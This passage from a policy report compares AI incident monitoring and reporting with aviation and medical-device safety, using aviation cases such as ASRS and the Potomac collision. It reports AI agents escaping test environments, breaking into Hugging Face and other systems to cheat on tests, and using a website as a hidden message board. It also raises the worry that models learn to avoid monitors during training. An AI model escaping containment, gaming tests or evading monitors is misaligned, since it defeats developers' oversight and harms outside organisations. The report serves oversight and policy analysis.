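Six is a small number, so chance alone could have made it quite different. The runs were not independent, because the four that hit one organisation used the same test scenario. If they had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

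The denominator is a bigger problem. A run can produce this kind of incident only if it has a working route to the internet, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs did. If 5,000 did, the rate among those runs would be 120 per 100,000. The numerator also leaves out near misses. In a later review of recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had used various errors in the set-up of their test environments without compromising any outside system. An estimate of how often containment fails would ideally count those cases too.

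The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The models were assigned to break into a computer, ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models, and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. None of this applies when someone asks Claude to draft a letter, so the rate there is probably far lower. Anthropic believes its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. But public use is also far larger. Even at a hundredth of the measured rate, a billion runs would include more than 400 like these. The figure also combines three models that behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real, and the next model may behave differently again.

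No live monitor stopped any of the six runs. For the most part, there was no live monitor to do so, because the runs lacked the usual monitoring as well as the usual filters. Anthropic says that it watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for rare events. If reviewers check a random fraction *f* of all the runs, their chance of seeing at least one of the six is

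P = 1 − (1 − f)⁶

A 1 per cent sample of the runs gives reviewers a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of the problem, and a 10 per cent sample gives them a 47 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewers would need to check about 39 per cent of the runs, or some 55,000 transcripts, and they would still have to recognise the problem.

The full search found all three incidents in a day. The earliest dated from April, so detection took up to about three months, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. It is encouraging that logs could reveal these incidents, but the case is less encouraging about anticipating risks, since Anthropic began searching only after another company's incident had suggested what to look for.

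### Separating exposure from harm

Nobody outside the developers has a denominator like Anthropic's for turning incident counts into rates. Public databases count incidents, and the count rises if a system becomes more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists take more interest. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur) separately, then comparing how fast each has grown.

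They try this on chatbots and self-harm. Exposure is the number of conversations in which people in the United States seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (conversations) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
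| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

One public database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. On these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the total number of harmful ones grew, so the sixfold increase in entries does not mean that chatbots became six times as dangerous. Both the risk per conversation and the total matter, because a safer product can still harm more people if its use grows.

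Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of these conversations rather than counting them. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to estimated US users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the result by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests, which used difficult conversations. The 60 per cent in the table is the share they assumed for 2024. An error in the number of users affects harm and exposure alike, so it largely cancels out, but if OpenAI's tests make its newer models look better than they are, part of the improvement is not real. With rough allowances for error, their model gives a 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell as use grew, 32 per cent to no clear conclusion, and 10 per cent to both growing.

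The method is useful when a known hazard may be occurring at an unexpected rate. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it will not identify new ways of causing harm, because the analyst has to name the harm before estimating it. It also works poorly for deliberate misuse. The researchers could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks, because attackers do not report their attempts and failed attacks are rarely discovered.

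### The privacy objection to logging

Better exposure figures require better logs, but the logs contain what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A company that stores these conversations can misuse them, lose them to thieves or have to hand them to a court. Removing names may not be enough to protect users' privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, and Rao and colleagues note that the times and details in an incident report could identify a user. Some sharing is also illegal without consent or would break a developer's promises to its business customers.

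One way to protect privacy is to study conversations only in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio tool, which Rao and colleagues discuss, reports patterns across many conversations. But a summary without individual cases would not show that one client's invoices had vanished. Sidhu and colleagues suggest collecting as little sensitive data as possible, obtaining consent or anonymizing the data, and keeping an auditable record of where the data goes and how long it is kept. They admit that this conflicts with keeping enough detail to reconstruct an incident. For example, Anthropic could not have found the April runs in July if it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days.

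The objection is much weaker for a developer's own tests. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so the company could keep and search every transcript without reading anyone's private conversations. Full logging of tests and training therefore seems easy to justify. The balance is closer for public use, where it makes sense to keep more detail about agents that can delete files or spend money than about chatbots that can only talk.

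### What European law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires "providers" of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to monitor them after they go on sale. Providers are companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. A frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system, but a company that builds one into a hiring tool may become the provider of such a system. Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that supports the Act, sets out similar monitoring for developers of the most capable models. Mengesha and colleagues observe that both texts call for data from a range of internal and external sources, but neither specifies how to analyse it. A developer could arguably comply by collecting complaints without calculating a rate.

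*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect before those duties apply, even if it formally applies earlier.

The postponement did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of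 the most advanced models. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. A developer that ignores a request or answers misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

These requests are a real power and may reveal that a developer monitors very little, but they are less likely to reveal a failure the developer has not noticed. In early July 2026, Anthropic could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning the April incidents.

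### Where the comparison with medical devices breaks down

A bone plate stays the same after surgery, so a registry can follow it for years. The Australian registry took about four years to show that the ASR hip was failing too often, and a frontier model may have several successors in that time. Participants in Rao and colleagues' study complained that they had to adapt to vendors' rapid releases, and that new features arrived before anyone had worked out how to monitor them. People can use a popular model millions of times within days, so a developer can quickly measure a failure that is common and immediate. But if a harm takes two years to appear, the model that caused it may no longer be in use.

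The registry could also count revision operations, but a general-purpose model has no single outcome to count. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also consider harm spread so thinly across thousands of people that no individual case shows it. A registry would also struggle to detect an implant that made every patient very slightly worse.

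Rao and colleagues and Sidhu and colleagues both define their subject as monitoring after deployment, so neither survey would have covered Anthropic's pre-release test runs. Since July 2026 Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its staff's use of frontier agents and has put real-time classifiers into its higher-risk training environments. Monitoring during training creates a problem that medical device makers don't face. Training rewards some behaviours over others, so a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this.

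A developer cannot monitor a model that anyone can download. A person with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own computers. The developer then has no logs to search and cannot measure how much people use the model. It also cannot recall the model, as participants told Rao and colleagues. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole chain of companies that deploy AI. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers could keep logs and accept complaints much as a developer does. When a copy runs on a private machine, the first person to notice a failure may be its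 victim, who may not be able to tell which model was responsible, or even that an AI was involved.

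## How aviation learns from incidents and near misses

When an airliner nearly hits a mountain, its crew usually know that something went wrong and can often explain why. Aviation regulators put effort into getting that explanation from them. Independent investigators also study accidents, and airlines search the data that their aircraft record on ordinary flights. This system gives near misses much more weight than US medical device rules do. Even so, it did not prevent the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 or a midair collision near Washington in 2025, although the regulator already had evidence of the danger in both cases.

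### Three channels

Pilots and other aviation workers can report near misses voluntarily and in confidence. The main American scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a form of passive surveillance that NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Reporting is compulsory for accidents and serious incidents, and an independent body investigates them. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules in Annex 13 of the convention that governs civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that built, registered or operated the aircraft can take part. ICAO recommends publishing a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

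These investigations aim to prevent future accidents. The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025) explains that the board assigns no blame, and that federal law bars the use of its reports in a lawsuit for damages. This gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to dispute the findings. But the FAA can decline to adopt the board's recommendations.

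Flight data monitoring finds problems without relying on anyone to report them. Aircraft record their speed, height and control settings throughout a flight, and analysts use software to find flights that went outside set limits, such as a landing approach that was too fast. This is active surveillance, and because it covers routine flights as well as bad ones, it can measure the true rate of these events. However, it finds only the kinds of event that the analysts have defined, and it doesn't reveal what the crew were thinking. If a crew descended too early because they misunderstood an instruction, the recording can show the early descent, but only the crew can explain the reason.

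### The crash that led to voluntary reporting

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died.

Six weeks before the TWA crash, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The NASA newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline warned its own pilots, but that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The near miss had revealed the same fault that later killed the TWA passengers, but the airline did not pass the warning on to TWA.

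The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA should receive the reports instead. Pilots had reason to distrust the FAA, which could suspend their licences for their mistakes. AOPA, a pilots' association, reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA recognised its role as an enforcer would discourage people from using the programme. NASA knew a good deal about aviation and could not punish pilots. It began taking reports on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for the service.

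A drawback of this arrangement is that NASA cannot order anyone to correct a problem, so it has to persuade the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer to act.

### One report's route through NASA

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to wait in a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly until there is room to continue. The controller expects a right turn, but the pilot turns left and passes uncomfortably close to another aircraft. The pilot later discovers that the cockpit chart and the controller's chart show different turn directions.

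The pilot describes the event on a NASA form, online or on paper, which has an identity strip at the top for their name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgently to deal with it. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, so they can recognise a hazard that a clerk would miss. If the controller has also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record.

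An analyst may then telephone the pilot, for example to ask which edition of the chart was in use. These calls can fill the kind of gap that weakens many reports in the FDA's device database, but they are possible only while NASA still knows who the pilot is. NASA then removes everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved, and returns the identity strip with a time stamp as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip, destroys the original report, and adds the anonymized version to a public database.

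If the analysts think a hazard should be corrected, they alert whoever has the authority to correct it. They issue a bulletin for urgent problems and a "For Your Information" notice for others, and they raise some of both in a monthly call with the FAA. In 2023, NASA sent a notice about a holding pattern at the Gipper radio beacon, in airspace controlled from Chicago. An FAA office confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for the pattern and said it expected to have them corrected by 5 October.

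Linda Connell, then director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest some years ago that reviewers read every report but fully processed only 20 per cent. She said funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

### What the safe harbour covers

The pilot in the example may have broken a flight rule by turning the wrong way. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the scheme's terms, offers two protections.

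First, the FAA will not ask NASA for a report that might identify someone, and it may not use a report, or anything derived from one, to take action against anyone. Reports about crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

The other protection applies when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from the controller. It may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions are met:

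- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

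The waiver is narrower than "immunity", the word pilots often use for it. Its terms do not mention revoking a licence. The FAA can still record a violation, so a pilot who uses the waiver once may be unable to use it again for five years. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent also excludes some honest mistakes. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Most air traffic controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.

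The 10-day limit probably encourages reporting more than a longer one would. Ten days after turning the wrong way, a pilot may not know whether the FAA has noticed. Filing a report takes half an hour and may save the pilot's licence, so it is safer to file. A pilot who could wait for a letter from the FAA before deciding would often not file.

### What the reports have changed

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Pilots filed 69 per cent of that month's reports and flight attendants 15 per cent.

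The best evidence that these reports change anything comes from small corrections, like the one to the Gipper charts, where both the alert and the reply are on record. In another case from 2023, NASA passed on a concern about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the closed area for a taxiway. NASA picked these cases as successes, so they do not show how often an alert leads to a correction.

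NASA also says that ASRS contributed to much larger changes. These include the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which forbids crews to chat or do unnecessary tasks during critical parts of a flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. NASA describes the input from ASRS as considerable in both cases. Both claims are plausible, but NASA is assessing its own programme, and crashes and laboratory research also encouraged these changes. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

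### Why the counts are not rates

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent. Reports fell because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, leaving fewer flights to report on, not because flying had become safer.

Dividing by the number of flights would correct for this, and aviation has that figure, whereas the FDA lacks an equivalent for medical devices. But the rate would still depend on how willing people are to report. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how controllers began to file far more reports once they had a programme of their own, though their work had presumably not become more dangerous. The safe harbour also skews the numbers, because it gives pilots a stronger reason to report events that might bring a penalty than equally dangerous events that broke no rule.

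A rise in incident reports may mean that people are more willing to report problems or that more problems are occurring. When reports rose in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may well be right, but busier airports or more mistakes could also have caused the increase. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. Even 100,000 reports cannot show whether flying is becoming more dangerous, although one detailed report can be enough to get a chart corrected.

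### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Indonesian investigators found that another crew had struggled with the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them regain control, and they flew on to their destination. As with TWA 514, an earlier crew had survived the problem that caused the crash, but this time the warning came only a day ahead, and the crew's note to the maintenance staff left out much of what had happened.

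The FAA acted quickly at first, issuing an emergency directive on 7 November that told pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that was moving the tail. It also carried out a statistical risk assessment, which a US House of Representatives committee made public in December 2019. The assessment estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software.

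The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it judged that the directive would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software. This may have been easier to believe because the estimate covered the fleet's whole life. If a fleet flies for 40 years, 15 crashes average one every two to three years, and fewer in the early years, when only a few hundred of the thousands of expected aircraft are in service. Waiting a few months would therefore have looked fairly safe. But according to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, the calculation assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within seconds, during a barrage of alarms.

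An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, killing another 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March.

The FAA knew within days what kind of fault had caused the first crash, and within weeks it had quantified the danger. The decision to keep flying went wrong because it relied on an assumption about pilots, the 99 per cent figure, that nobody had tested properly. More reports might have helped a little, but someone would still have had to question that assumption.

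### The Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

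The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path along the east bank of the Potomac with a maximum height of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter flying at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet beneath an aircraft on the normal approach to that runway, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear of them.

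The NTSB searched existing records for earlier close encounters. Its 2025 report gives counts of them, and *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chair's testimony to Congress, adds more. Some of the counts cover periods that end slightly after the collision.

| Source | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Position data on commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters with a helicopter less than 1 nautical mile away sideways and 400 feet vertically |
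| The same data | The same period | 85 encounters at less than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically |
| Radar data on helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters |
| Alerts from the FAA's automated risk system | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 alerts of all kinds near the airport |

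The position data cover 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings, which gives the following rates:

Close encounters = 15,214 / 944,179 ≈ 1.6 per 100 flights

Very close encounters = 85 / 944,179 ≈ 9 per 100,000 flights

Pilots voluntarily reported about 18 close calls a year, while the position data showed about 390 encounters a month between helicopters and airliners. The monthly figure overstates the danger, because in many of these encounters the helicopter pilot could probably see the airliner and was keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. Even so, the gap between the two counts is large.

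The FAA held most of these data but did not use them to look for this risk. It had never used the radar data to track how close helicopters came to airliners. Its automated system flagged individual events, but the staff who reviewed the alerts mostly checked for rule violations. They classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or years.

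The Army knew even less. It had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters, so it did not know that they often flew above the route's maximum height. Its local brigade had no reports of near midair collisions, and its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Many of them may not have known about the near misses, because when a helicopter sets off an airliner's collision alarm, the helicopter's pilot gets no warning unless it carries the same equipment. The FAA also had no established process for telling the pilot afterwards. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms.

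Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in March 2025, "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed" (WTOP, *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route along Potomac River*, 2025). That is only part of the explanation, because controllers at the airport had identified the danger without such analysis. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. The group made further recommendations in later years, and members remembered getting no explanation of why the FAA had not adopted them. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its chart specifications used that term only for hazards on the ground.

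The FAA took 44 days after the collision to remove that stretch of Route 4 from its charts.

The NTSB completed its investigation in January 2026, just under a year after the collision, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026) reports that the board named no single cause. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The board also blamed heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, and found that the FAA's air traffic branch had had several opportunities to identify the risk. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It asked the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

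The investigation also showed that a safe harbour against fines and suspensions does not protect employees from a manager who resents bad news. Controllers at the airport said they felt comfortable filing confidential reports, and ASRS's counterpart for controllers received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023. But some staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic branch feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

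### Conditions behind aviation's success

Airlines around the world fly thousands of aircraft built to a small number of designs, to the same airports and with much the same procedures. When one crew misreads a chart, the lesson is therefore useful to every other crew that uses that chart. The designs also change slowly enough for lessons to stay relevant for years.

Most people who report are trained professionals. They share a technical vocabulary and know what a normal flight looks like, so they notice small departures from it. Unlike passengers, they also hold licences that the FAA can suspend, so the safe harbour is valuable to them.

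Failures in aviation tend to be visible. A crash is impossible to hide, and a crew that has nearly crashed can usually tell. The Army helicopters were an exception, and the reporting system failed there. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, and airlines share an interest in safety because one company's crash can frighten customers away from all of them. Despite this shared interest, controllers in Washington were under constant pressure to fit in more flights, and one manager testified that they would "just make it work".

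Finally, ASRS has had fifty years to earn people's trust. The FAA says that nobody's confidentiality has been breached while NASA has run the system, and a single well-known breach could have discouraged pilots from reporting for a long time. NASA now runs a similar scheme for American railways, health care and firefighting have developed their own, and several researchers have proposed one for AI. A new scheme could copy the reporting form, the 10-day limit and the removal of names immediately, but it would still have to persuade its first reporters to trust its promise of confidentiality before it had a track record.

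## Incident reporting rules for frontier AI

Most of the new laws on frontier AI require a report only after serious harm, such as a death, whereas NASA accepts pilots' reports of near misses. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems without killing or injuring anyone, so the agents' developers could plausibly argue that they had nothing to report. US federal guidance published that October starts instead from whether an agent broke the limits set on it, but the guidance is voluntary.

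### Five sets of rules compared

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the deadlines that the article lacks. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The main American laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the federal practices on 16 October 2026.

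| | EU Article 55 and Code | EU Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California's | Control incident |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None |
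| Recipient | AI Office | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar body for 24-hour reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Centres at NIST and the NSA |
| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | No | No, apart from some cases of deception | As in California | Yes |
| Training and testing | Yes under the Code, but the Act exempts research and testing before release | No | Yes, if the event meets the definition | As in California | Yes, the main focus |
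| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher | Set in national law | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

Under both EU duties, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives a developer two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, but the developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

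California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

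This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with making a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

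State legislatures have twice passed a broader trigger that did not become law. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. New York's legislature passed similar wording in June 2025, but the governor signed the bill on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. In *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe the definitions in New York's law and an Illinois law, SB 315, as essentially the same as the one in California's SB 53. Like New York's law, SB 315 has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

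On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Requiring developers to look for such incidents is different from requiring them to report what they find. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described SB 53 with its original deadlines and narrow definition. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized summaries of the reports every year from 1 January 2027. The first may contain little, because Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

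The rules also differ on whether people outside the company can report. SB 53 gives the public a way to report a critical safety incident. The EU's complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026), and complainants have to identify themselves. Engineers and contractors with inside knowledge can use a separate, anonymous channel, and companies that build on another firm's model can complain about that model's developer.

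These channels do little about software that no large developer controls. Matias and Zhang, responding to New York's new regulation, write that users had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. A reporting duty that applies only to frontier developers will miss many of the incidents these tools cause.

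### The Hugging Face breach against each threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained information that could help them cheat on the test. Nobody was physically hurt, but few people in AI policy would call the event minor, so it is a good case for checking the reporting thresholds.

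California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), from the local news site Mission Local. Their conclusion is understandable under the law's definition. The breach caused no known death or injury, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. A loss of control counts only if it injures someone, which left only the deception clause. Officials could have tried to use it, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to elicit an escape. But they would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

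California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was investigating the breach, and a coalition of Republican attorneys general from other states was also investigating it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by Politico. Prosecutors can investigate an incident that the company had no duty to report, but only if they learn about it.

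Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply, because a model in a hacking test is not a high-risk system as the Act defines it. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 required a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that this breach was reportable, since it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They add that the European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

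The doubt about future incidents arises because the rules define an incident by its consequences. Suppose an agent escapes from a test twice in the same way. The first time, it enters a hospital's network and exposes patients' records, which could well infringe the patients' fundamental rights. The second time, it enters a shop's network and finds only a list of opening hours. The developer's safeguards failed equally badly both times, but the developer may have to report only the first escape.

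The Act also exempts research and testing before release. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If only the prototype had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

OpenAI did eventually notify the EU. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, cites Commission officials as saying that both companies had informed them of their incidents before making them public. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they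 had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. So even a disputed report gave the regulator something to follow up. Uuk's summary does not mention any fine.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would probably have led to the same answer as California's. The federal practices did not exist in July, but they would clearly have covered the breach as a control incident, because OpenAI's agents took significant actions that nobody had asked for and defeated the controls on their test.

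### The RubyGems incident that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI interpreted its European duty more narrowly in another case. RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download shared software, suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had done so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw.

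In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026), a Commission spokesperson confirms that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. It did report the Hugging Face breach, the worst incident then known, so Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

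The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require reporting, as Euractiv's article acknowledges, although its headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules. Under the harm-based definition, OpenAI has a fair case that it did not have to report, because a four-day pause in registrations is hard to call an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI also may not have known in May what its agents had done, and a company cannot report an event it has not connected with its own model.

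Regulators would still have had good reason to want this report. The RubyGems incident happened two months before the Hugging Face breach, and in both, agents being tested reached the internet when they were not supposed to. A prompt report might have led someone to ask whether other tests had the same weakness. The first airline crew to misread the Dulles approach in 1974 gave a similar warning, which also failed to reach the people who needed it.

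### Control incidents and near misses in the federal practices

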